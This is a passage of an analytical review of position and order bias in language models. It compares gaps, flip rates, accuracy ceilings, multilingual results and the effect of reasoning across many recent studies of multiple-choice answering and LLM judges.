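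Worked examples in the prompt can also give a model a preference for certain letters. Qwen3-1.7B, answering directly after five examples, lost 56.9 points of accuracy when the correct answer moved from A to B. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct answers in such examples may not be spread evenly over the letters.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which tested video question answering, also found a threshold instead of a steady improvement. Across ten configurations, weaker models leaned more towards the first option, with a rank correlation of −0.954 between accuracy and this lean. But one weak model, Phi-3.5-Vision, accounted for the pattern, and the more capable models showed no trend. These models, including the strongest, still avoided the last option, which a study that measured only the preference for the first option would have missed.

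### Fewer gaps, but not always fewer changed answers

When prompts included no examples, telling the models to think step by step reduced the average gap from 8.0 points to about 3.5. The gap fell for six of the eight models, most for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-235B. GPT-5.2 stayed at 3.6, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 1.6 to 3.4.

Li and colleagues also ran the two DeepSeek models in thinking mode, DeepSeek's reasoning mode, and describe thinking models as "nearly immune to position bias". DeepSeek-V3.2's scores varied less across positions with thinking than without. DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of only 1.5 points with step-by-step prompting, so thinking had little left to reduce. The model's accuracy was also lower with thinking. The paper plots these scores but doesn't give the gaps as numbers. For multiple-choice questions, the general claim therefore rests largely on DeepSeek-V3.2. Whether reasoning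 also makes judges more consistent is a separate question.

A model can change many of its answers and still have a narrow gap, because the changes can cancel out. As with the first-shown share, only questions on which the model's answer changes can contribute to the gap. The flip rate here is the share of questions on which the model's choice differs between any of the orders tested. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows that the gap can never exceed this flip rate. DeepSeek-V4, with a gap of 8.1 points, therefore changed its answer on at least 8.1% of questions, while GPT-5.2's gap of 2.2 points sets a minimum of only 2.2%.

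The true number can be far above that minimum. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions through all four positions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost equally accurate with the correct answer in each position. The standard deviation of its accuracy across positions was 0.42 points, so the gap between its best and worst positions can't have been more than about 1.2 points. Yet it changed its answer on 22.5% of the questions.

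Reasoning can also close the gap without making the answers steadier. When Hanna and Feng asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason first, the standard deviation fell from 5.56 to 0.81 points, but the flip rate only fell from 54.7% to 53.3%. The answers still changed on more than half of the questions, but they no longer favoured particular positions. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate fell from 20.3% to about 13%, and its accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Li and colleagues report only gaps, so we can't tell whether step-by-step reasoning also made the answers steadier in their tests.

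Statistical corrections can have the same limited effect. One method estimates how strongly a model prefers each letter and then divides that preference out of its answers. Ok and colleagues found that this reduced the average gap from 16.7 to 9.6 points on questions with at least three options, but the flip rate stayed the same. Combining the answers from an order and its reverse reduced the flip rate, but partly by making wrong answers more consistent. The share of questions on which a model chose the same wrong option in every order rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by only 2.8 points.

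### Wider gaps in other languages

Li and colleagues repeated the test in four other languages, using 1,425 translated MMLU questions in each. They told the models to think step by step and gave no examples.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
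| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

The gap was wider than in English in 30 of the 32 comparisons. Smaller samples explain a little of this, because noise alone creates a gap between the best and worst of four scores, even if the model has no preference. For a model with 80% accuracy on 1,425 questions, noise could add about two points at most, which is too little to explain a gap of 20 or 30.

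GPT-5.2's gap of 20.8 points in Chinese is wider than that of the smallest Qwen3 model, and Li and colleagues do not explain why. GPT-5.2 does not seem to have general trouble with the order of Chinese text. In another test, models had to find an answer in one of 20 documents, and the team moved the right document to five different places in the list. GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese on that test was only 2.7 points. Qwen3-32B was similarly uneven across languages, with a gap of 2.6 points in Chinese and 29.5 in Arabic. Testing each model only in English would have missed these differences.

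DeepSeek-V4 had a narrower gap than V3.2 in all five languages, which is the most consistent sign of progress in these results. This finding holds for one style of prompt, and the two models differ in size as well as age.

Judges can show the same difference between languages. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested three families of models that judge responses about images, and found more position bias outside English in all three. The average bias score was 11.0 in English and 14.4 in other languages for Qwen3-VL, 15.8 and 31.2 for InternVL-3.5, and 5.1 and 10.0 for Gemma-3.

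A model has to guess more often in a language where it can answer fewer questions, so its position preference affects more answers there, even if the preference is equally strong in every language. The same applies when one model can answer more questions than another.

### Why a high score leaves little to measure

If a model averages 98% across the four positions, its shortfalls from a perfect score add up to 8 points. The gap is widest when the whole shortfall is at one position, with a score of 92% there and 100% at the other three. So the gap cannot exceed 8 points, however biased the model is. Ok and colleagues give the general rule that, with *K* options, the flip rate cannot exceed *K* × (1 − accuracy), and the gap cannot exceed the flip rate.

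The gap would normally be much narrower than 8 points. Take a model that knows some answers for certain and guesses the rest by position. Each guess is right in one of the four placements, whichever position the model prefers, so

share of questions guessed = 4/3 × (1 − average accuracy)

gap = share guessed × (rate of guessing the favourite position − rate of guessing the least favoured one)

The table compares a total preference, in which the model always guesses A, with a mild one, in which it guesses A 40% of the time and each of the other letters 20%.

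| Average accuracy | Questions guessed | Gap with a total preference | Gap with a mild preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2.7% | 2.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 90% | 13.3% | 13.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 80% | 26.7% | 26.7 points | 5.3 points |

An older model with 80% accuracy and a mild preference would have a gap of 5.3 points. A newer one with 98% accuracy that always guessed A on questions it couldn't answer would have a gap of 2.7. The newer model would look half as biased, although its preference was five times as strong. Real models don't divide questions so neatly into known and unknown, and position can also change answers they are only fairly sure of, but high accuracy still limits how large the gap can be.

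Hanna and Feng's results show how closely flip rates track error rates. They gave the same four models the MMLU questions and ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 easier school science questions. The last two columns show each flip rate divided by the share of wrong answers.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | ARC accuracy | ARC flip rate | Flips per error, MMLU | Flips per error, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
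| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

All four models flipped much less often on ARC, the easier test, but their errors fell about as steeply. Flips per error fell at most slightly for any model, and rose for GPT-4.1 mini. That model's flip rate still dropped from 20.3% to 6.1%, so a lower flip rate on easier questions doesn't show that a model is less sensitive to order.

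Ok and colleagues found the same connection in a larger study of 41 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, tested on 12 benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. This is not only because high accuracy leaves little room for flips, since the connection also held where accuracy was too low to limit the flip rate. Answers changed mostly on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities, even among questions that it got wrong in every order. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, had already proposed that order effects come from uncertainty between the leading options combined with a position preference.

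Accuracy was only weakly related to how unevenly the changed answers were spread across the letters. The unevenness followed each model's preference for particular letters, which Ok and colleagues had estimated on separate questions. More accurate models in this collection changed fewer answers, but there is little sign that accuracy removed the preference behind the changes. The simple model predicts this pattern when a judge detects quality gaps more clearly but keeps its bonus for one position. However, the language models tested are much less capable than the best current ones, and the correlations don't establish a cause.

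### Where bias can still be detected

Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tried to find the range of model accuracy in which a test can detect position bias. This is a single-author preprint, and the details here come from its abstract. Tamba ran questions from five MMLU subjects with the options in every order on GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, making 24,000 calls in total. Bias was statistically detectable only where a model's normal accuracy was roughly 60–95%. Tamba publicly registered predictions before seeing half of the data.

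Tamba argues that standard MMLU is too easy for every frontier model, so a lack of measured bias there means "not measurable, not unbiased". The warning is sound, but the upper limit of 95% accuracy probably depends on the size of the test. Four options have 24 possible orders, so if Tamba ran each order once, 24,000 calls would cover only 50 questions per model and subject. A model with 96% accuracy would then get the equivalent of two questions wrong, which is too little to show much about its preferences. More questions would make a smaller bias visible. Li and colleagues used 14,042 questions and measured gaps of 8.1 points in English for both DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2.

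The ceiling doesn't explain the lower limit as well, since a model that often guesses should have more room to show a preference. Tamba's explanation is that the load of processing the question hides differences between subjects. Among the detectable cases, accuracy in weaker models fell steadily as the correct answer moved from A to D, while in a narrow band of more capable models it dropped mainly at D. Tamba links the drop at D to ambiguous content, but the pattern of accuracy alone can't establish that the questions were ambiguous.

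MMLU is becoming less useful for comparing the newest models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several frontier models have scored above 90%, and that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported MMLU score. Other exams have become even easier for strong models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) found that shuffling the options had no meaningful effect on eight reasoning models taking the American law school admission test. GPT-5 answered 98.8% of 1,037 questions correctly. With only about 12 errors, shuffling could hardly have changed its score, even if it had chosen by position whenever it didn't know the answer.

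### What a narrow gap permits one to say

If a newer model has a narrow gap on an easy test, its score there depends little on where the correct answers were placed, which is useful to know when comparing exam results. A narrow gap also puts a limit on how large the net effect of position can be on similar questions asked in the same language with the same kind of prompt.

A smaller gap does not establish that the newer model's position preference is weaker than its predecessor's. Testing that requires the two models to be uncertain at about the same rate, which means giving the newer one harder questions or questions with no right answer. An easier check is to divide the gap by the error rate. If the gap and the error rate both fell by half from one model to the next, the newer model may have guessed half as often with the same position preference.

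A narrow gap also does not show that a model will judge consistently. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a gap of only 1.6 points on MMLU when it answered directly without examples, yet it reversed its choice on about 30% of the story pairs that it decided in Mazur's benchmark.

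## Experiments that make the right choice less clear

An experiment can come closer to isolating the effect of difficulty than a comparison of MT-Bench with JudgeBench can, by keeping the questions the same and removing information a model needs to answer them. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) did this in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* with 7,609 questions from SQuAD-it, an Italian reading test in which a passage contains the answer to each question.

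Five models chose between two answers, A and B, in both orders. In the first condition, they had the passage and a question, and chose between the right answer and a plausible wrong answer written by Google's Gemini 2. In the second, they had the same question and answers but no passage. In the third, they again had no passage, and Gemini 2 had written both answers to be wrong and unrelated to the question.

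Removing the passage makes the question harder, but a model that learned the fact in training can still pick the right answer. When both answers offered are irrelevant, there is no right choice, so more knowledge can't help. This last condition therefore tests ambiguity, even though the paper places all three conditions on a single scale of uncertainty.

### How far each model leaned

Labruna and colleagues used two of the measures from Shi and colleagues, position consistency and preference fairness, but show the results only as bars in a chart. Their accuracy figures allow a closer look. A question that a model gets right in both orders adds equally to both accuracies, so if every reply is usable,

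accuracy with the right answer first − accuracy with it second = *a* − *b*

where *a* and *b* are again the shares of pairs on which the model picks the first or the second answer twice. This difference is preference fairness with its sign reversed. The table gives the first-shown share among usable replies, with the matching fairness score in brackets (negative for a lean towards the first answer). It also gives the highest consistency that the accuracies permit, counting an unusable reply as inconsistent.

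| Model | First-shown share, passage | No passage | Two irrelevant answers | Highest possible consistency, passage | No passage | Two irrelevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% (−0.10) | 66% (−0.33) | 86% (−0.72) | 90% | 56% | 21% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% (−0.01) | 52% (−0.03) | 41% (0.18) | 99% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 51% (−0.02) | 58% (−0.16) | 70% (−0.40) | 97% | 83% | 53% |
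| Gemini 2 | 51% (−0.02) | 47% (0.07) | 33% (0.34) | 98% | 91% | 51% |
| Phi-4 | 51% (−0.01) | 44% (0.13) | 70% (−0.40) | 99% | 85% | 53% |

These figures rest on the assumption that the paper scored unusable replies as wrong. The results for irrelevant answers support this assumption, because under it Llama picks the first answer on 65% of items in each order, and the two rates should match if neither answer is better. In that condition, about a quarter of Llama's replies were unusable, and almost as many of Gemini 2's. Labruna and colleagues think models often implicitly rejected both answers, and suggest adding a "neither" option in future tests.

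With the passage, all the models except Llama had almost no lean. Without it, the lean grew for every model, though by only about one percentage point for Gemma. Offering two irrelevant answers produced a much larger lean in all five.

The direction of the bias also changed for two of the language models. Phi-4 favoured the second answer when it had no passage, but the first when both answers were irrelevant. Gemma did the opposite. The fixed bonus in the simple model from earlier always favours the same position, so it can't explain these two results. It could explain the direction of the bias in the other three language models.

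### Was the growth exponential?

The paper describes position bias as growing "exponentially" with uncertainty. In exponential growth, each equal step in uncertainty multiplies the bias by the same factor. But the three conditions are only ranked by uncertainty, with no measured distances between them. Any three rising values can fit an exponential curve if we can choose those distances ourselves.

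The pattern doesn't fit well if we count the two steps as equal. The average distance of the first-shown share from 50% was 1.6 points with the passage, 7.2 without it and 20.4 with two irrelevant answers, so it rose by a factor of 4.6 and then 2.8. The second factor was smaller than the first for Llama, Gemini 1.5 and Phi-4 and larger for the other two models.

The share of wrong answers gives a measure of how much harder the task became when the passage was removed. Llama's errors rose roughly fourfold, from about 11% of usable replies to 43%, while its lean rose about three and a half times, so the two grew nearly in proportion. The error rate can't measure difficulty in the last condition, where every answer is wrong. The results support a rise in position bias, but they can't establish the shape of its relationship to difficulty.

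Labruna and colleagues also tested two English data sets based on human judgments. WebGPT has 14,346 pairs of answers that people had scored differently. Four of the five models favoured the first answer, picking it 59–73% of the time, while Gemini 2 picked it 48% of the time. Winning Arguments has 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One reply in each pair had changed the poster's mind. All five models favoured the second reply in these pairs, picking the first 15–35% of the time.

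The models saw the replies without the post they answered, so they had to predict what would persuade someone without seeing that person's opinion. Labruna and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models may have learned from online discussions that stronger arguments tend to come later, as rebuttals. The two data sets also used different labels and instructions, which could have affected the direction of the order bias.

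### Good options first, poor options last

*Fragile Preferences* varied the quality of the options. It asked models to choose the stronger of two résumés, or the better of two paint colours for a child's room. There were four quality tiers, and both options in a pair came from the same tier. For example, GPT-4o-mini compared Aqua Mist with Soft Sky Blue in the best tier and Onyx with Obsidian in the worst. The table shows how often each model picked the first option at temperature 1.

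| Model | Options | Best tier | Second tier | Third tier | Worst tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | Colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Colours | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

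Every model favoured the first option in the best tier and the second in the worst, though the models switched at different points. Averaging over all the tiers would hide much of this pattern. GPT-4o-mini, for example, strongly favoured one position or the other in every tier, but picked the first colour only 60% of the time overall.

As a tentative explanation, *Fragile Preferences* suggests that a model may compare each option with a standard absorbed from its training data, then overrate options above that standard and penalise those below it. The first option would then gain when both options are good and lose when both are poor. The paper notes that this doesn't easily explain the results with three options, where GPT-4o-mini picked the middle résumé 82–92% of the time in all but the best tier.

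The pattern may not hold for other kinds of choice. In the Italian experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemini 1.5 and Phi-4 favoured the first of the irrelevant answers, even though such answers are very poor. The evidence for colours is weak because each model saw only one pair per tier, repeated many times, so any other difference between the pairs could be mistaken for an effect of quality. The résumés are better evidence because they covered four professions.

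The size of these leans is not typical either. The researchers chose colour pairs in which neither option consistently won, which are the pairs where order was most likely to decide the outcome. This selection can explain why the leans are strong, but not why their direction changes with quality.

### Can order overrule a preference?

Order bias does little harm when a model has no preference between two options, but it matters more when it makes the model pick an option it would otherwise reject. At temperature 0, these two cases can look identical. In the main experiment, the model picked the same position at least 98% of the time in all twelve combinations of model and colour tier, so each colour won about half of its comparisons.

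*Fragile Preferences* separated the cases by asking again at temperature 1, where the choices vary. In its example, option X is worth 5 to a model, option Y is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. Without noise, the first option always wins. If we add random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's value, X wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and Y wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first. Averaged over both orders, Y wins 62.5% of the comparisons, which reveals the preference for Y that the bonus had hidden.

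The experiment included 600 such comparisons for each combination of model and tier. One option won significantly more often in eight of the twelve tests with colours and five of the twelve with résumés. Seven of the 24 results would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, so chance can't plausibly explain all of them. The most lopsided result was 66% to 34%.

Averaging both orders can hide part of a preference, as *OSCAR* showed, so even these figures may be too low. Claude 3 Haiku picked Pale Linen over Oyster 64% of the time, and whichever colour came second 80% of the time. Pale Linen therefore won about 94% of comparisons when it came second and 34% when it came first. Under the logistic rule, it would win about 74% if position had no effect. Yet at temperature 0, Haiku picked Oyster almost every time Oyster came second.

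Similarly, in the résumé tests, when a man and a woman both had second-tier résumés, GPT-4o-mini picked the woman 67% of the time across both orders. But when the woman came first, it picked the man 59% of the time. In most of those comparisons, order outweighed the model's preference for women, which had nothing to do with the quality of the résumés.

Order is therefore more than a tie-breaker in these models, at least if the choices at temperature 1 reveal what a model prefers. We still don't know whether order can make a model choose an option it ranks as clearly worse. *Fragile Preferences* compared options from neighbouring tiers and reports that the better ones won significantly more often, but it used these comparisons only to check the tiers. It tested order on pairs without a clear winner.

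Wrong choices on JudgeBench, or in the experiment by Usami and colleagues, don't show whether answer order overrode a judge's preference, because a judge that failed to identify the better answer had no preference to override.

### Telling a letter from a place

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, studied models' preferences for option letters and positions with NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions made of random words. Each question has four options, also made of random words, and the researchers randomly marked one as correct. A model cannot work out the answer, so it should score about 25%.

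They tested 13 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and varied both the labels and the way the models answered.

| Labels on the options | How the model answers | What could influence the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | With a letter | Place, the letter it reads, the letter it writes |
| Dashes | With a letter | Place, the letter it writes |
| A, B, C, D | With the option's full text | Place, the letter it reads |
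| Dashes | With the option's full text | Place |

Any preference that remains when the options are labeled with dashes and the model answers in full text can't be a preference for a letter. Comparing the other rows shows whether reading or writing the letter matters more. Nowak and colleagues found that changing the form of the answer reduced the models' scores more than changing the labels did, so writing a letter had more influence than reading one. Averaged over the 13 models, the score was 67% with letters in both the labels and the answers, and 35% with letters in neither.

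But a score of 67% on meaningless questions doesn't measure position or label preference. A model that always answers A scores 100% when the correct answer is at A and 0% when it is at B, C or D, which averages 25%. No fixed preference can raise the average above chance, so the models must have got information from somewhere else, probably the five worked examples in each prompt. When Nowak and colleagues moved the correct answer to a new place, they moved it in the examples too, so a model could answer C because all the example answers were C. GPT-OSS-20B, which averaged 95%, referred directly to those answers in its written reasoning.

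A fixed preference should appear instead in the difference between a model's best and worst scores as the correct answer moves. For Gemma-3-12B, this difference was 50 points with letters and under 5 with dashes and full text, which suggests that reading or writing letters caused most of it. For Nemotron-Cascade-8B, the same change increased the difference from under 7 points to 37. With letters, that model had scored at least 93% at every position by following the examples, which left little room for a preference to show. The difference shrank for eight models and grew for five.

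The paper also reports its scores inconsistently. In the original version of the test, where the correct answers are spread evenly over the four places, every model scored around 25% with letters according to the appendix, but the table of detailed results lists 34–99% for the same condition. The exact scores deserve little weight until someone resolves this contradiction.

The results on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, are cleaner because the worked examples stayed the same and only the position of the correct answer to the test question changed. Replacing the option letters with dashes and using full-text answers roughly halved the variance in accuracy across positions, averaged over the 13 models, and the variance fell for nine of them. Part of what looks like position bias on hard multiple-choice questions may therefore come from the letters. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten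 options per question, the same change made almost no difference on average. Nowak and colleagues say that their method exposes position bias but does not remove it.

### From these models to the newest ones

Unlike a comparison of benchmarks, the Italian experiment supports a causal claim. The same model judged the same two answers to the same question and leaned further towards one position without the passage, so differences in subject, style or quality gap can't explain the change. However, the instructions also changed, because the prompt without the passage told the model to choose the more plausible answer even if it thought neither was correct. The last two conditions used identical instructions, so the wording can't explain why the model leaned still further towards one position when both answers were irrelevant.

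The sizes and directions of these leans probably won't carry over to the newest models. Most of the models in the three studies were small or came out in 2024 or early 2025, and none is among today's strongest. A newer model may also remember more of the answers, so removing the passage may not make the questions as hard for it as for the older models.

When both answers are irrelevant, no model should have a right choice, however much it knows. Without the passage, Gemini 2 was right more often than Gemini 1.5 (74% of usable replies, against 69%), and its first-shown share was closer to 50%. With two irrelevant answers, its share was about as far from 50% as Gemini 1.5's, but in the opposite direction. Gemini 2 seems to have relied on position less often without having a much weaker preference for it. However, Gemini 2 wrote the wrong answers in both conditions, which might have affected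 its own results.

Claude Sonnet 4 changed few of its verdicts on MT-Bench when the order was reversed. But when it compared Onyx with Obsidian for a child's room, it picked the second colour 98% of the time, so reversing the order must have changed its choice in at least 96% of cases. This test used a single pair of almost identical colours, chosen because neither consistently won. A model with a low flip rate on ordinary comparisons can still depend heavily on order when two options are nearly the same, and Mazur's story pairs suggest that later models still depend on order in such cases.

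## Judges with and without reasoning before the verdict

Many recent models reason by default. If such a model judges more consistently than its predecessor, the improvement could come from its training or from the reasoning it does before each verdict. Switching reasoning on and off within one model keeps the training the same, so any difference comes from the reasoning.

### Thinking on and off in one judge

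*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the same prompt with thinking on and off. The judges compared pairs of preferred and rejected responses from RewardBench, each in both orders, across four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

The team tested only the 4-billion-parameter judge for bias, on a sample of 1,000 pairs. Averaged over six tests, its consistency was about 91% with thinking and 85% without. Only one of the six tests swapped the order of the responses. The others made changes such as adding a claim that 90% of people preferred one response or padding the rejected response. The table shows the judge's results on the swap test alone, next to its accuracy.

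| Category | Accuracy, no thinking | Accuracy, thinking | Same verdict in both orders, no thinking | Same verdict in both orders, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 76.4% | 96.4% |
| Average | 79.1% | 89.7% | 83.4% | 91.3% |

Thinking roughly halved the average rate of changed verdicts, from 16.6% to 8.7%. Most of that reduction came from the reasoning category, where the judge can work out which response is correct. On hard chat, the thinking judge still changed its verdict on a fifth of pairs.

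Some of these changes may be random, and the study doesn't report how often verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated. As a rough substitute, another of the six tests added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about an assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter. On reasoning pairs without thinking, the added sentence changed 15.6% of verdicts and the swap changed 23.6%. With thinking, the figures were 3.4% and 3.6%, so order no longer had a visible effect of its own. On hard chat, the swap changed more verdicts than the sentence did, by 11 percentage points without thinking and 9 with it. Each category had only part of the 1,000 pairs, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

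Thinking raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the computation. Combining three runs without thinking used three times the computation but raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain from thinking.

Thinking raised the smallest model's accuracy from 64.0% to 83.0% on ordinary chat and from 51.5% to 70.3% on reasoning, but did little on more difficult material, where accuracy stayed below 50% (46.6% on hard chat and 48.1% on safety). Jayarao and colleagues conclude that a judge needs a certain level of ability to be reliable. The model may still have done as well as guessing, because with thinking on, it gave no readable verdict on 7.0% of hard chat pairs and 4.3% of safety pairs. If those counted as errors, about half of its readable verdicts were right in each category.

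### More effort on a scoring scale

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) varied how much OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B reasoned, which users can set. The judge is given only one text and a prompt that lists the scores from 1 to 5 with a description of each. It writes feedback before it picks a score. A judge can favour whichever score comes first or last in the list.

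Xu and colleagues showed each text with the rating scale in ten different orders, so that every score appeared twice in each position. A judge with no position preference would therefore pick each position 20% of the time, however generous its scores were. On HANNA, a collection of stories, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 26.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 19.2%. But Gemma-3-27B was more biased overall than the smaller Gemma-3-12B, and it picked the last position 29.3% of the time.

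More reasoning effort did not steadily reduce the bias. Xu and colleagues measured it with a chi-squared statistic, which is zero when a judge picks all five places equally often. Values above 9.49 indicate significant bias. For GPT-OSS-20B on HANNA, the statistic was 151 at low effort, 43 at medium and 58 at high. Because chi-squared grows with the square of the imbalance, the imbalance roughly halved from low to medium. The rise from medium to high is small enough that it could be chance. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no bias on HANNA in the main experiment (3.1), so more effort could not reduce it much.

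Prompting judges to reason more carefully helped only slightly. Across six judges, an instruction to check the text step by step weakened the position preference by 8% on average, perhaps because the basic prompt already asked for feedback. Adding worked reference points for the two ends of the scale weakened it by 34%.

How much reasoning effort improves accuracy also depends on the model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), more effort raised GPT-OSS-120B's agreement score from 0.72 to 0.84, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 0.84 with about four times as much reasoning.

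A higher effort setting doesn't guarantee that a model reasons at all. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 18 dilemmas about values, 40 times each. The model reasoned on none of the 720 prompts at low or medium effort and on only 157 at the maximum. A comparison of effort settings can therefore consist mostly of answers given without reasoning.

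### Finding a difference or defending a choice

Reasoning could make a judge more consistent by uncovering a real difference between two answers. It could also produce arguments for an answer that the judge already favours because of its position. The simple model can represent both effects. Let *d* be the quality difference that the judge perceives after reasoning, and let *k* be the factor by which reasoning changes the original position bonus *b*. The verdict then flips when

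|*d*| < *k*|*b*|

Reasoning removes the effect of order if *k* is 0, leaves it unchanged if *k* is 1, and strengthens it if *k* is above 1.

Suppose *b* is 0.2 and *d* was 0.1 before reasoning, so the verdict flipped when the order was swapped. If the judge then finds an error in the worse answer, *d* might rise to 0.5, and the better answer would win in both orders even if *k* is 1. But if the answers are equally good and *k* is 2, the judge prefers whichever came first by 0.4 instead of 0.2, and has written arguments for that answer. Reasoning could therefore make the same judge more consistent on pairs with a right answer and less consistent on pairs without one.

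The results for Qwen3 fit the first effect. On hard chat, the 4-billion-parameter judge got 22.5% of items right only with thinking and 4.0% right only without it. On reasoning, the figures were 16.6% and 1.7%. A judge that merely defended its first impression would not correct so many more mistakes than it introduced. In the document test by Li and colleagues, which also has right answers, thinking models' performance varied less with the position of the right document.

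Reasoning seems to help less when there may be no right answer. It had no consistent effect on Mazur's story pairs. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a wider comparison, found that reasoning models resisted order effects much better on factual questions than on questions of human preference, where they favoured the last option. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a similar bias toward the last option, so reasoning may not have caused it. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that leaving out written reasoning reduced cases of extreme position bias in pairwise judging, although reasoning seemed to help in some harder settings.

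*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing between economic options. The estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and changed direction for Qwen3 8B, from 0.31 to −1.14. The paper suggests that the explanations may rationalise the bias. But reasoning generally made the choices less random. If the estimate measures bias relative to noise, as *b* does in the logistic rule, the drop in noise could explain some of Llama's increase, though not Qwen's change of direction.

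Larger models gave a different result on the value dilemmas, which also had no right answer. Won and colleagues counted a dilemma as "locked" if a model usually gave the same letter after they swapped the options. Turning on reasoning reduced the number of locked dilemmas from seven of 18 to four for Claude Opus 4.8, and from five to three for Claude Sonnet 5. These changes are small, and a model with no preference would appear locked on about a third of dilemmas by chance, so the remaining locks don't establish a position preference.

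### Strong judges on hard pairs

JudgeBench had become too easy for the best judges. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. Each pair has a design from a published machine-learning paper and a copy with one methodological flaw added. The judge must pick the sounder design. The median edit changed only 2% of the text.

The table shows how often judges were right in only one order, and so reversed their choice, with reasoning set high.

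| Judge | Pairs right in only one order | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 258 | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 261 | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 299 | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 435 | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 605 | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 871 | 46.9% |

Even with extensive reasoning, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far less consistent on these harder pairs than on JudgeBench, where they flipped on only 2.2% and 2.0% of pairs, respectively. When a judge was right in only one order, the original design often came first in that order, so the flips tended to favor the first position.

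The rates probably overstate how often these judges would flip on other difficult pairs. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models had judged correctly in both orders, which left a higher share of pairs that cause flips. Opus 4.6 also wrote the flaws, which might have made them harder for it to recognise. After a human review, the team estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid, so ambiguity may also explain some flips.

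In every model with adjustable reasoning effort, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose with more computation, though the gains became smaller. But Opus 5 at its lowest effort matched or beat most other models at their best settings, so longer reasoning can't be the only cause of the difference between generations.

The written reasoning also contains signs of the second effect. In one example, a model called the exclusion of failed cases from a win rate a "red flag" when the original design came first, but praised it when the original came second. Ebadian and colleagues list such contradictions as a recurring failure but do not say how common they are.

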